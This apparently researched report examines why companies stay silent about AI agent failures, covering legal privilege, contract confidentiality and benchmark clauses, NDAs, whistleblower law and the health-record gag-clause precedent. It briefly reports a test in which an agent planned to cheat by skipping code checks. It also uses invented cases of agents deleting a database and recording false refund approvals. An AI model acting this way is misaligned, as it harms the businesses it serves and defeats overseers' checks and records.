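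Customers of a company that uses AI agents have much less information about it than a stock analyst does. They may read that most companies have had trouble with agents, but they can't tell whether their own bank or shop is one of them. Silence about an agent is therefore likely to arouse even less suspicion than silence about a cyberattack.

Share prices alone seem too weak a motive for this secrecy. Tosun, in *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity*, also found that the market's reaction to a company's first disclosed hack was short-lived, although the effects on company policy lasted up to five years. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Amir, Levi and Livne's summary of their own research, suggests that companies usually justify silence by calling an attack immaterial, but that the true reason is probably litigation, since lawsuits follow disclosure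 almost automatically.

One of their results seems to contradict this, because the companies that disclosed were more often in high-tech industries, where the risk of litigation is higher. The explanation may be that fear of lawsuits over an attack makes a company want to hide it, while fear of shareholder lawsuits over concealed bad news gives it a reason to disclose. Clear rules may matter too. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade on news of an attack before disclosing it when state law clearly required a report. They were inclined to trade on what they had withheld when disclosure depended more on their own judgment.

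### Lawyers and the unwritten report

After a cyberattack, a company often calls a lawyer first, and the lawyer hires the technical investigators. One reason is legal privilege, which in the United States has two parts. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, including those with experts the lawyer needs. Work-product protection covers material prepared because of expected litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, and a report the company would have commissioned anyway for business reasons may not be protected.

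Capital One, a US bank, lost such a dispute in 2020. The year before, it had discovered a breach affecting about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The next day it hired a law firm, which engaged the cybersecurity company Mandiant to investigate and report to the lawyers. Customers sued and asked for the report. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020), the court asked whether litigation was a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote the report, and whether the report would have been written in essentially the same form without the prospect of litigation.

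Capital One passed the first part of the test but failed the second. It already had a contract with Mandiant for the same services, and it had initially paid for the work from a budget for "business critical" expenses. It had also shared the report with its regulators, its outside auditor and about 50 employees who were not lawyers. A magistrate judge ordered the bank to hand the report to the customers' lawyers, and a district judge upheld the order on June 25, 2020.

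The customers got the report, but the ruling also gave other companies reasons not to write or circulate one. Capital One's wide distribution of the report helped show that it had a business purpose, yet a company that wants to fix its systems needs to tell the people who run them what went wrong. Sullivan & Cromwell advised companies to decide after any breach whether a report was necessary and, if it was, to limit who saw it outside the legal department. Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* later advised companies to consider managing who receives updates on an investigation and how they receive them.

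*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews, conducted between 2020 and 2022, with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others about what they did in such cases. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half told them not to as standard practice. One lawyer said that written reports fell from 75% of their cases to at most 25% after the Capital One ruling. Another found it easier to tell the other side, "I'm sorry, we don't have one." An investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.

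The most embarrassing failures may be the least documented. Lawyers were more willing to commission a report when the company's defenses had been sound, and one said some findings were so bad that "you don't want to reduce that to writing". Several also kept written security recommendations to a minimum. One worried that a client might get nine recommendations, adopt three, and then suffer an attack that one of the other six would have prevented. Many lawyers thought spoken advice was enough. Investigators disagreed, because employees leave, details get lost, and an IT manager can't use a conversation from last year to argue for a bigger budget.

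Schwarcz and colleagues note that interviews cannot establish how common these practices are, so "about half" of 23 lawyers is not an estimate for all breaches. They recruited partly from insurers' lists of approved law firms, and firms that depended on insurers for work were especially likely to avoid reports. The researchers also did not interview companies' general counsels. But investigators and insurers described the same habits, and the lawyers had little reason to invent them.

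The study covered cyberattacks, but the same advice would make sense for an agent failure that could lead to a lawsuit. After the misdirected mail, a lawyer might well discourage a written analysis. But one lawyer said the only time to commission a full report was when the incident hadn't affected anyone, because then there was no risk that anybody else would see it. So the company could end up with a thorough explanation of the deletion and never share it outside the company.

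The agent's logs would be harder to protect, since the court in the Capital One case treated event logs as evidence that plaintiffs could obtain. But while a log might show that an agent used a particular credential, someone still has to work out why the agent had it and whether anyone failed to act on an earlier warning. If that analysis is missing, other companies lose the part they could learn most from.

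Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege for incident response that would not depend on lawyers. A company would keep the privilege even if it shared its findings with insurers, regulators or business partners. In return, it would have to disclose specific technical evidence. This requirement is essential, since the privilege alone would make it easier for a careless company to avoid responsibility.

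### What each party stands to lose

A vendor that announces a failure tells prospective buyers as well as existing customers. It can often fix the product quietly instead, which protects its own customers but leaves companies running a rival agent unaware that their agent has the same weakness.

If the failure becomes public anyway, the vendor has an interest in blaming the customer's setup, as Amazon did with Kiro. That setup will often have weaknesses the vendor can cite. In EMA's survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% followed a policy of giving agents the least access possible, and only 34.2% checked an agent's authorization at the moment it acted. A deployer that expects to be blamed has one more reason to keep quiet, even if its contract allows it to speak.

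The deployer also has to think about its customers and its insurer. An insurer sees claims from many companies and could learn which precautions work, but Schwarcz and colleagues found that insurers almost never receive investigators' written findings, even for attacks whose costs they cover. Lawyers usually answer insurers' factual questions by phone because they worry about losing privilege and about giving the insurer grounds to refuse the claim, for instance if the company misdescribed its security when it applied for the policy. Some insurers were interested in requiring reports but said it would depend on their market power and on whether other insurers did the same.

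Insurers also helped put lawyers in charge. One investigator said that many emergency numbers on cyber insurance policies connect directly to a law firm. These law firms then choose the investigators, who told Schwarcz and colleagues that they feared upsetting the lawyers more than upsetting the company under attack.

A deployer gains almost nothing by warning competitors. A private complaint to the vendor might get the problem fixed, but a warning to competitors mainly saves them money. One lawyer in the privilege study asked opposing lawyers for the technical traces of an attack, which other companies could have used to check their own systems. The opposing lawyers refused, which the lawyer called a detriment to the entire community.

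### A worked example: whether to report the refunds

The online shop whose agent paid 300 improper refunds shows how these incentives combine. The dollar figures and probabilities here are invented for illustration. The shop loses the refunded money whether or not it reports the failure, so that loss doesn't affect the decision.

Suppose a public report would cost the shop $15,000 in staff time and legal review, $65,000 in lost customers and copycat fraud, and $20,000 in legal claims. Publicity would make the vendor fix the agent sooner, which is worth $10,000 to the shop, so reporting would cost a net $90,000. If the shop stays silent, there is a 10% chance that someone will discover the refunds anyway, which would cost it $300,000 because it would also look dishonest. The expected cost of silence is therefore $30,000, which is $60,000 less than the cost of reporting.

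Now suppose that 200 other shops use the same agent, and each has a 5% chance of a similar failure costing $20,000. A warning that prevented all of those failures would save them an expected $200,000 in total. That is more than three times the $60,000 the first shop would give up by reporting, but the first shop would receive none of the savings.

| Change to the example | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
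|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $90,000 | $30,000 | Silence |
| The chance of discovery rises to 40% | $90,000 | $120,000 | Reporting |
| A law adds a $1 million fine for concealment | $90,000 | $130,000 | Reporting |
| The same fine, but a 2% chance of discovery | $90,000 | $26,000 | Silence |
| The shop can report in confidence | $35,000 | $30,000 | Silence |
| The shop can report in confidence, and later discovery costs it only $200,000 | $25,000 | $30,000 | Reporting |

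With the original figures, reporting becomes cheaper than staying silent once the chance of discovery passes 30%. This threshold differs from Amir and colleagues' 40%, which measures what investors already suspect. A large fine changes the shop's decision only if the shop thinks it might get caught. In the case of the invented supplier login, the supplier sees only a valid password, so even a severe penalty might have little effect.

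A shop that reports in confidence avoids the lost customers and legal claims, but it still has $15,000 in costs against a $10,000 benefit from a faster fix. The 10% chance that someone else will reveal the refunds doesn't change, so the shop is $5,000 worse off than if it had done nothing. A scheme that promises only confidentiality could fail for this reason. The last row includes a modest reward: a shop that reported in good faith suffers less if the story later comes out. This is enough to make reporting the better choice. A discount from an insurer or access to other companies' reports could have the same effect if it was worth more than $5,000.

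Real companies can't calculate this so neatly. They will often know the cost of a lawyer's time much better than the chance that a failure will be discovered, and the manager who decides may be thinking mostly about keeping their job.

### Failures that companies miss

Many companies may also report nothing because they have not noticed their agent misbehaving. In HiddenLayer's survey, 31% of respondents did not know whether they had suffered an AI security breach in the past 12 months, so at most 69% could have known of one. In the previous edition, 74% definitely knew of an AI breach in 2024. The respondents may have differed, but the comparison gives no sign that detection is improving.

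Other surveys suggest the same weakness. In EMA's survey, 47% of respondents lacked a reliable list of their agents, and just over 46% could not easily produce a complete record of what a particular agent had done in the past 30 days. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 68% were confident that they could monitor their agents, yet 41% had discovered previously unknown agents more than once. Confidence seems to rise with seniority. Among WitnessAI's respondents, 68% of top executives were fully confident that they could see the AI tools and agents with access to company data, compared with 46% of vice presidents.

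These vendors sell detection tools, so they also have an interest in this result. Poor detection can't be the whole explanation, because respondents must have known about the breaches they withheld, and EMA's respondents must have known about the near misses they described.

The two explanations fit different failures. A company would notice the deletion within minutes, so its silence would be a choice. It might never notice the refunds, because they are logged under a person's name, or it might notice them and discipline that person without suspecting the agent. The supplier login might look normal to both companies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that failures can arise between different organizations' agents in places no single organization's controls can reach. Each company might see only its half of such an event and find nothing wrong, even if both were paying attention.

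A company can also notice an event without recognizing it as agent misbehavior. Engineers who restore a deleted database may record an outage, and a finance team may record an accounting error. A later search for agent incidents would miss both, even though nobody hid anything.

Some companies may avoid looking for failures so that they have nothing to report. The privilege study by Schwarcz and colleagues partly supports this. Investigators were wary of suggesting tests that the lawyers had not requested, and one lawyer asked a security firm to leave an alarming assessment in draft. But most interviewees doubted that fear of disclosure often stopped companies from testing their defenses before an attack, because the benefits of testing were much larger than the risk. The fear seems to affect what companies write down more than whether they test, although agents that a company hasn't listed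 may be easier to ignore than its main network.

A duty to report would therefore work much better for some failures than for others. It could get the deletion reported, since the company knows about it from the first morning. It would not help with the supplier login until the purchasing company kept a record of which passwords its agents use and had someone check it.

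## What contracts forbid customers and employees to say

A company that wants to warn others about an agent failure has usually signed a contract with the vendor, and the engineer who found the failure has usually signed one with the company. Both contracts may require secrecy. The vendors' terms allow customers to disclose more than they might assume. Employees have less freedom, and the laws that protect them mostly cover reports of lawbreaking to a government agency.

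### Four vendors' terms

In most business software contracts, each side promises not to disclose what the other tells it in confidence. OpenAI's standard business agreement of May 2025 applies this promise to business, technical or financial information that is marked confidential or that the recipient should recognize as confidential. An updated version took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes in companies' terms. But OpenAI's April 2026 version for US federal agencies has the same basic promise of secrecy and the same limits on publicity.

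Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which also has a version for federal buyers, defines confidential information similarly. The table compares both vendors' terms with Microsoft's terms for online services and Salesforce's *Main Services Agreement* (2026).

| Vendor | What the customer must keep confidential | Who owns the agent's output | Public statements and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
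| OpenAI | What OpenAI marks confidential or the customer should recognize as confidential | The customer | No public statement about the relationship without written permission |
| Anthropic | Much the same | The customer | No ban on customers' statements or on benchmarks |
| Microsoft | Non-public information, under its separate customer agreement | Microsoft treats it as the customer's data | Benchmarking is not on the list of prohibited uses |
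| Salesforce | Much the same as OpenAI, plus "the Services", the contract's terms and the prices | The customer keeps its own data; the agreement does not deal with output separately | No access for monitoring performance or for benchmarking |

If the coding agent in the invented deletion ran under OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms, the commands that destroyed the database were outputs and belong to the company that lost it. Both vendors also treat prompts and outputs as the customer's confidential information, so the vendor must keep them secret but the customer is free to share them.

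Even if a contract lets customers report failures, they can't share evidence the vendor withholds, such as an agent's written reasoning. Ezell and colleagues describe a test in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning revealed a plan to cheat by skipping the checks on its code.

The vendor's explanation of a failure is also harder to share than an account of what the agent did. If a support engineer writes privately that a bug made the agent ignore its instructions, the customer has probably received that explanation in confidence. The customer could still describe the agent's behavior to other companies, but might need permission to tell them about the bug.

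Salesforce's terms are harder to interpret because they list "the Services" as Salesforce's confidential information. Read literally, that could cover everything a customer learns by using a Salesforce agent. A narrower reading seems more likely, since the definition begins with information that one party discloses to the other and excludes what the public already knows. A shop that found 300 improper refunds in its own ledger did not learn about them from Salesforce. But a cautious lawyer might advise the shop to keep quiet, because it would have to pay for the court case that settled the question.

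Trial and beta terms mostly shift risk to the customer. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) and Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* provide beta products "as-is" and add no secrecy obligation for customers. Anthropic limits its liability for beta products to $1,000 or the customer's fees over the previous 12 months, whichever is less. It also runs special-access programs that can carry further terms.

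xAI, which develops the Grok models, is stricter. It offers beta features to business customers "on a confidential basis" and counts them as its own confidential information. A company that watched an xAI beta agent delete a database could breach its contract by describing what the feature did. Early users often meet a product's faults before anyone else, so secrecy at this stage could suppress some of the most useful warnings.

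### Telling a peer, a regulator or the public

After the deletion, a company under either OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms could tell another company what happened or give its own records to a regulator, as long as it left out anything the vendor had told it in confidence.

Anthropic's terms make it simple for customers to tell the public about an agent failure. The publicity clause, which ConductAtlas' *Publicity and Logo Use* reproduces from the company's public terms, only lets Anthropic name its customers and asks them to consider providing a favorable quote. OpenAI's clause is stricter and forbids either side to "make any public statement about its relationship with the other Party" without written permission. If a customer posted that an OpenAI agent had deleted its database, that would arguably be such a statement.

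The clause seems aimed at marketing, since it also covers the use of names and logos, and a court might well interpret it that way. The agreement also incorporates OpenAI's Sharing and Publication Policy, which has welcomed research on weaknesses in its models, but the agreement takes priority if the two conflict. The customer could avoid the problem by writing only that "a coding agent" had deleted its database, but then other companies wouldn't know whether they were using the same product.

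If the shop's refund agent came from Salesforce, the shop could probably tell another shop or a regulator about the refunds, provided it protected its customers' personal data and left out Salesforce's prices and contract terms. Investigating the failure would be riskier, because Salesforce does not let customers access its services "for purposes of monitoring their availability, performance or functionality" or for benchmarking. Seeing the agent fail during ordinary work is not benchmarking. But to give others evidence rather than an anecdote, the shop would have to run the agent many more times, say a hundred, and count how often it records a false approval, which comes much closer to benchmarking.

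Salesforce sells tools for logging what its agents do, so it presumably doesn't object to every check. But the clause contains no exception for safety tests. Salesforce's *Master Subscription Agreement* from about 2008 had almost the same wording, many years before AI agents.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Salesforce all let a customer disclose confidential information when the law requires it, but the customer must normally notify the vendor. Anthropic also expects the customer to help with any effort to prevent or narrow the disclosure. A company that volunteers information to a regulator can't rely on this exception, because no law requires the report. It can still share facts that were never the vendor's confidential information, which would include most of what it knew about the deletion or the refunds.

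### Evidence of enforcement

There seems to be no public case of an AI vendor suing a business customer for describing an agent's mistake. Railway answered Crane's public complaint with a fix rather than a lawsuit, but that is only one case, and suing a founder during a crisis would have looked terrible.

A lack of lawsuits is also weak evidence that companies make no private threats. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement sends most disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. A dispute over a customer's criticism might therefore leave no public record.

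Vendors can also make customers cautious without suing. The same agreement lets OpenAI suspend service if the customer violates it. Salesforce's (2024) terms for developers class benchmarking without permission as a material breach. Under Salesforce's main agreement, a customer that fails to fix a material breach within 30 days of written notice can lose the service and still owe the fees for the rest of the term. Even a small chance of that might alarm a business that runs its customer service on Salesforce.

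### Benchmark bans and the New York ruling

Bans on publishing test results began with databases. In 1983 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and two colleagues published a comparison of database systems in which Oracle's product did badly. Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, reportedly complained to DeWitt's department. Oracle then barred customers from publishing benchmark results without its permission, and other database companies copied the restriction, which became known as a DeWitt clause.

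Some vendors later relaxed these bans. Databricks, a data-software company, dropped its ban in 2021. Law Insider's *Common use of Microsoft Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause that lets customers publish benchmark results for some components of Microsoft's .NET software if they meet certain conditions. In return, Microsoft may publish its own tests of any competing product the customer makes. A vendor worried about unfair tests could use a similar clause to require testers to explain their methods, which would protect the vendor without hiding the results.

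The best-known legal challenge to such a ban involved Network Associates, which then made McAfee antivirus software. The company told customers, on its disks and download pages, not to publish benchmark results or reviews without its consent. In 1999, a magazine published an unfavorable comparison that included one of the company's firewalls, and the company cited the restriction and demanded a retraction. New York's attorney general sued, and in January 2003 a state court ruled against the company.

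The court based its ruling on the ban's deceptive wording. Network Associates had presented the restrictions as "rules and regulations", which could make customers think a government had imposed them. The company had also left them out of the license, which it described as the whole agreement. People sometimes cite the ruling as proof that benchmark bans are invalid, but the court did not decide whether a clear ban in a signed contract would be enforceable, and a ruling by a New York trial court doesn't bind courts in other states. Salesforce's ban appears on the first page of its agreement, so the shop could not easily argue that the ban was deceptive.

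The case shows that a restriction can work even when it may be unenforceable. Most people who read the one on the disk would have assumed they could not publish a review, without comparing it with the license or hiring a lawyer to do so.

Congress dealt with a similar problem for consumers in the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016. The act voids any term in a standard contract that stops an individual from reviewing a product or service, if the individual had no real chance to negotiate the contract. It covers performance assessments as well as ordinary reviews. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can enforce it.

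The act probably doesn't help the shop or the software company. It protects an "individual" who is a party to the contract, and courts usually take that word to mean a human being. A freelance programmer who accepted a coding agent's terms personally would have a better claim than a company with 50 engineers. The act also lets contracts protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and it excludes employment contracts. Congress has protected business customers more directly in one industry, health-record software.

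### Settlements that buy silence

A vendor can also ask for silence after a failure, as part of a settlement. Even a modest settlement offer is attractive because the vendor's standard terms leave the customer little to sue for. Salesforce and Anthropic exclude claims for lost profits and limit most other claims to roughly a year's fees. Anthropic also excludes lost data, which would be the main loss in the deletion. OpenAI makes customers responsible for the actions and transactions of its agentic features, and Microsoft makes them responsible for the agents they build.

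The company that lost its database might therefore accept a refund or a few months of free service in return for dropping its claims. Settlements often include a promise to keep both the payment and the dispute confidential. Such a promise can be much more restrictive than the standard terms, because it can name the incident and explicitly bar the customer from discussing it. Nobody knows how common these deals are for agent failures, since customers who keep the promise don't disclose them.

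Regulators have acted against some agreements of this kind. Between 2020 and 2023, J.P. Morgan Securities asked retail clients who received credits or settlements of more than $1,000 to sign confidential releases. The releases allowed clients to answer questions from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, but not to contact it on their own initiative. The SEC objected under Rule 21F-17, which bars anyone from impeding people from reporting possible securities violations to it. The firm agreed in January 2024 to pay $18 million.

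That rule would help the shop's owner only if the refunds involved a possible securities violation, which is unlikely for a small private shop. Florida has a broader law against settlements that conceal a public hazard, but improper refunds probably don't qualify, because the law defines a hazard as something that has caused injury and is likely to do so again. In most places, then, the shop could accept money to keep quiet about the refunds, although a private settlement would not remove any legal duty to report them.

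### Employees' promises and OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees usually sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) when they are hired. It forbids them to share the employer's confidential information, which may include the agent's logs, the rules it follows and any internal report on a failure. The NDA restricts the engineer far more than the vendor's terms restrict the deployer, because almost everything the engineer knows about the failure belongs to the employer. Outside researchers who accept a reward for finding a security flaw often promise confidentiality too.

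A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even if it is true and reveals no secrets. An engineer could breach an NDA by showing a friend the refund log, and a non-disparagement clause by posting that the company gives its agents too much access. These clauses can also bind former employees, since many companies ask for one in exchange for severance pay.

OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement was unusually harsh. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that departing employees had to promise never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the promise, could lose equity they had already earned, which for some people was worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign and expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth.

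Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take back equity. Within days, OpenAI removed non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released former employees from those terms, unless the company had also agreed not to disparage them.

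If Altman's account is right, OpenAI never used its harshest penalty. The threat could still have kept people quiet, because an employee deciding whether to speak couldn't know that the company wouldn't use it. Counting lawsuits or canceled shares would therefore miss most of such a clause's effect.

OpenAI ended these terms because of publicity and staff pressure, before any court or regulator had ruled on them. Employees of an ordinary company that uses AI agents would have less influence. Few journalists would investigate the exit agreements of a mid-sized insurer, and its engineers are easier to replace than leading AI researchers.

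### Whether a bank engineer could report the refunds

Some laws override these promises of secrecy or protect the person who breaks them. To see what these laws cover, suppose the refund agent returns fees to a bank's account holders, and an engineer at the bank discovers the 300 improper refunds and the false approvals.

| Law | What it protects | Does it cover the engineer? |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Telling the SEC about a possible securities violation | Probably, if the bank is publicly traded |
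| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Giving trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report suspected lawbreaking | Yes, but only against a trade-secret claim |
| Federal law on bank employees | Telling a federal banking agency or the Attorney General about a possible violation or gross mismanagement | Probably |
| California's SB 53 | Reports by safety staff at developers of the most advanced AI models | No |
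| EU whistleblower directive | Reports of breaches in listed areas of EU law | Possibly, if the bank is in the EU |

The engineer's best argument under the SEC rule is that the false approvals may have broken US law, which requires publicly traded companies to keep accurate records and adequate financial controls. The engineer could reasonably suspect a violation even if the refunds were small, and the bank then could not use an NDA to stop the engineer from contacting the SEC. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its exit agreements made employees give up whistleblower rewards. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's employment agreements had broken the same rule.

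The engineer also needs protection from being fired. The Dodd-Frank Act gives securities whistleblowers the strongest federal protection, but the Supreme Court held in 2018 that it protects only employees who have reported to the SEC. An engineer who tells only a manager would have to rely on another law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud or securities violations internally, but an agent's mistake may not look like fraud.

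The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 would protect the engineer from a trade-secret lawsuit for confidentially giving the agent's logs to a government official or a lawyer, as long as the sole purpose was to report or investigate suspected lawbreaking. But it wouldn't stop the bank from firing the engineer, and it doesn't cover sending the logs to a newspaper or another bank.

The law on bank employees is probably the most useful, since it protects reports of gross mismanagement as well as possible violations. An engineer at an online shop has no equivalent federal protection, although some states protect employees more broadly. An employee could therefore report the same refunds and false approvals much more safely at a bank than at a shop.

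California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits developers of the most advanced models from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The law separately requires developers to report critical safety incidents.

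SB 53 doesn't protect the engineer, because a bank that buys an agent doesn't train frontier models. The protection also covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and the law limits "catastrophic" risks to those such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Even an OpenAI employee who saw a customer's agent issue false refunds would probably have no claim under the law.

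EU law offers broader protection. The 2019 whistleblower directive covers financial services, consumer protection, data protection and several other areas, and since August 2026 it has also applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. If an employer punishes someone who has reported a breach, the employer must prove it had another reason. Employees cannot sign these rights away. The directive also protects some public disclosures, for instance when someone has reported a breach to the authorities and they have not acted in time.

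The engineer would still need reasonable grounds to believe the bank broke a rule in one of the listed areas. Overly generous refunds may break only the bank's own policy. The false approvals give the engineer a better case, especially if they suggest the bank failed to control its computer systems as EU financial rules require.

The invented deletion shows a weakness that these laws share. A company whose agent destroys the company's database may not have broken any law, so an engineer who reported it could have no protection. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they focused on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

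The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close part of this gap in the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, and House members introduced a companion bill. It would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a regulator, Congress or someone within the company, and no employment contract could waive their rights. Both bills went to committee and will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

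The act would cover the use of AI as well as its development, which makes it more relevant to deployers than SB 53. But 300 refunds or a lost database would rarely endanger public safety, so the engineer would usually still need to identify a law that was broken. The act would protect reports to officials and employers, so it would offer little protection to an engineer who warned another bank using the same agent.

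## Health-record software: a ban on gag clauses

Doctors use electronic health record software to see a patient's history, test results and prescriptions, and to order drugs and tests. In 2009, Congress began a program of roughly $30 billion to move American hospitals and doctors onto these systems. Faults in the software can hurt patients. Some systems, for example, have filled in a default dose without the doctor knowing. For years, vendors' contracts contained gag clauses that discouraged hospitals from describing such faults to others. A federal rule restricted these clauses in 2020.

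Health-record software is the closest precedent for AI agents because the hospitals were business customers bound by a vendor's contract, and each had configured the software in its own way.

### What the contracts said

Tahir's *Doctors barred from discussing safety glitches in U.S.-funded software* (2015), a Politico investigation, drew on 11 contracts with six of the biggest vendors, obtained through public records requests in New York City, California and Florida. All but one of the contracts had a clause that could keep a lot of information from the public. Los Angeles County's contract with Cerner, worth up to $370 million, counted source code, prices, and "models, displays and manuals" as the vendor's confidential information. The county's health department and its employees needed written consent to reveal any of it.

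The word "displays" matters because many faults are in the layout of a screen. A doctor can write that an ordering screen is confusing, but another hospital may need to see the screen to know whether its own has the same problem. *Assessing the Status Quo of EHR Accessibility, Usability, and Knowledge Dissemination* quotes a hospital's chief medical informatics officer whose vendor asked to approve every screenshot before publication. The vendor had a document setting out its limits on screenshots, but the officer was not allowed to share it.

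Many contracts also had a hold-harmless clause, which frees the vendor from responsibility for errors or defects in its software. Vendors argued that they could not practice medicine, so the clinicians using the software should catch its mistakes. CAP Today's *Newsbytes* (2011) reported that the American Medical Informatics Association called these clauses unethical. Koppel and Kreda had criticized them in the medical journal JAMA in 2009. Penn Medicine, where Koppel worked, listed remedies that included legal standards making it easier to disclose a product's faults. Although a hold-harmless clause doesn't forbid disclosure, a hospital that expects to take all the blame for an unsafe feature has a reason not to mention it.

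Some lawyers objected to the term "gag clause". RealClearHealth's *Overcoming Contractual Barriers To EHR Research* (2015) cited attorneys who had negotiated hundreds of these contracts without seeing one that banned criticism. Tahir found no direct evidence of such a ban either, although a lawyer for a hospital group in Maine said she had seen some. Vendors said they rarely invoked the confidentiality clauses, and only to protect intellectual property. Both sides could be right, because a doctor could publicly call the software terrible but get into trouble for showing why, and the explanation is what would help another hospital. Salesforce's terms could have a similar effect on companies that use its agents.

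### What hospitals could not learn from each other

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the federal certification program for this software, asked the Institute of Medicine to study the software's safety. The institute was part of the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government. Its report, *Health IT and Patient Safety* (2012), concluded that nondisclosure and hold-harmless clauses contributed significantly to gaps in knowledge about the risks.

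One study in the report checked 3,850 computer-generated prescriptions and found errors in almost 12% of them. The rate ranged from 5.1% to 37.5% depending on the system. Hospitals choosing software would want to know each system's rate, but the researchers did not have permission to disclose it. They could only advise buyers to evaluate each system themselves.

Naming the product would not always be enough to warn other hospitals. Two children's intensive care units, in Pittsburgh and Seattle, installed the same ordering system, and deaths rose significantly in Pittsburgh but not in Seattle. Seattle's researchers had visited Pittsburgh and corresponded with its staff for months to find out what went wrong. In Pittsburgh, staff could not enter orders for patients coming by critical-care transport until they arrived, which delayed treatment. At the same time, the hospital had moved its drugs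 to a central pharmacy, a change unrelated to the software. Seattle involved its intensive care staff in the design and prepared standard sets of orders in advance. A useful warning about an AI agent would need similar detail, such as what credentials the agent had and which actions needed a person's approval.

The Institute of Medicine's committee considered restrictions on sharing information "the most critical barrier to patient safety and transparency". This was largely a judgment, because the committee found very little evidence of how often vendors used gag clauses or how the clauses affected users. It said the fear of legal action might be enough to keep people quiet. The committee also suspected that staff often failed to recognize harm caused by software and usually didn't report it when they did. Most harmful events in medicine go unreported even at hospitals with strong programs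 to encourage reporting, so removing the clauses could solve only part of the problem.

The committee wanted the government to find out how common the clauses were. When ONC proposed a ban in 2019, there was still no official count, and the agency was asking the public whether many were in use, according to WBUR (2019). In 2015 ONC had told Politico that it strongly opposed the clauses but could not police them.

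### How the ban works

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 added conditions to the federal certification of health-record software, which gave ONC a way to act. One condition covers what vendors let people say. Vendors wanted certification because the federal subsidies were for using certified products.

eCFR's *§ 170.403 Communications* lists six subjects on which the communications rule, 45 CFR 170.403, protects communication: the software's usability, its security, its ability to work with other systems, users' experiences with it, the way people have used it, and the vendor's business practices in exchanging health data. How far the protection goes depends on who receives the information and why.

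| Information about these subjects | Reporting a safety hazard to a government agency | Telling other hospitals or the public |
|---|---|---|
| A description of a confusing screen | Protected | Protected |
| Screenshots | Protected | Protected, but the vendor can limit them to the number needed and forbid most alterations |
| How the software works behind the screen | Protected | The vendor may forbid it |
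| Faults found only while testing an unreleased version | Protected | The vendor may forbid it until release |
| What the vendor's own employees know | Protected | The vendor may forbid it |

The protection for safety reports to the government covers even confidential information and intellectual property. It also covers reports to accreditation bodies and to patient safety organizations, which collect and analyze reports from hospitals. A vendor can restrict public use of its intellectual property, but no more than necessary, and it can't block "fair use", the limited copying that copyright law allows for purposes such as criticism. For example, a vendor generally can't prevent a blog post about a usability problem, according to ONC's *The Communications Condition of Certification* (2022).

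Since June 30, 2020, vendors have not been allowed to sign, renew or enforce contracts that break the rule, although ONC did not enforce this until April 5, 2021. If an older contract contains a banned clause, the vendor must remove it when it next changes or renews the contract. Until then, it must tell the customer every year that it will not enforce the clause. The annual notice is sensible because a hospital employee who remembers signing a confidentiality agreement may not know that part of it no longer applies.

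ONC can ban a vendor from certification for breaking the conditions, and it publishes a list of bans. The better-known penalty of up to $1 million per violation is for information blocking, which means interfering with the exchange of patients' health data, according to ONC (2020). Losing certification could be much more expensive than a fine. In 2017 eClinicalWorks, whose software 130,000 providers used, paid $155 million to settle accusations of rigging the certification test, Fortune reported. The company denied the accusations. But a ban would disrupt every hospital that depends on the vendor, so ONC might hesitate to impose one over a gag clause.

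The rule doesn't ban hold-harmless clauses, so a hospital may still fear that describing a fault will increase its own liability. The rule also binds only the software's developer, so it doesn't stop a hospital that buys its system from restricting what staff say about it. A hospital that builds its own system counts as a developer and can't silence the employees who use it.

### Whether more people spoke up

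There is little evidence that the ban changed what people say, but some vendors have at least changed their stated positions. In its *Communication Condition of Certification Notice*, the medical software vendor ModMed promises customers that it will not enforce any contract language restricting protected communications.

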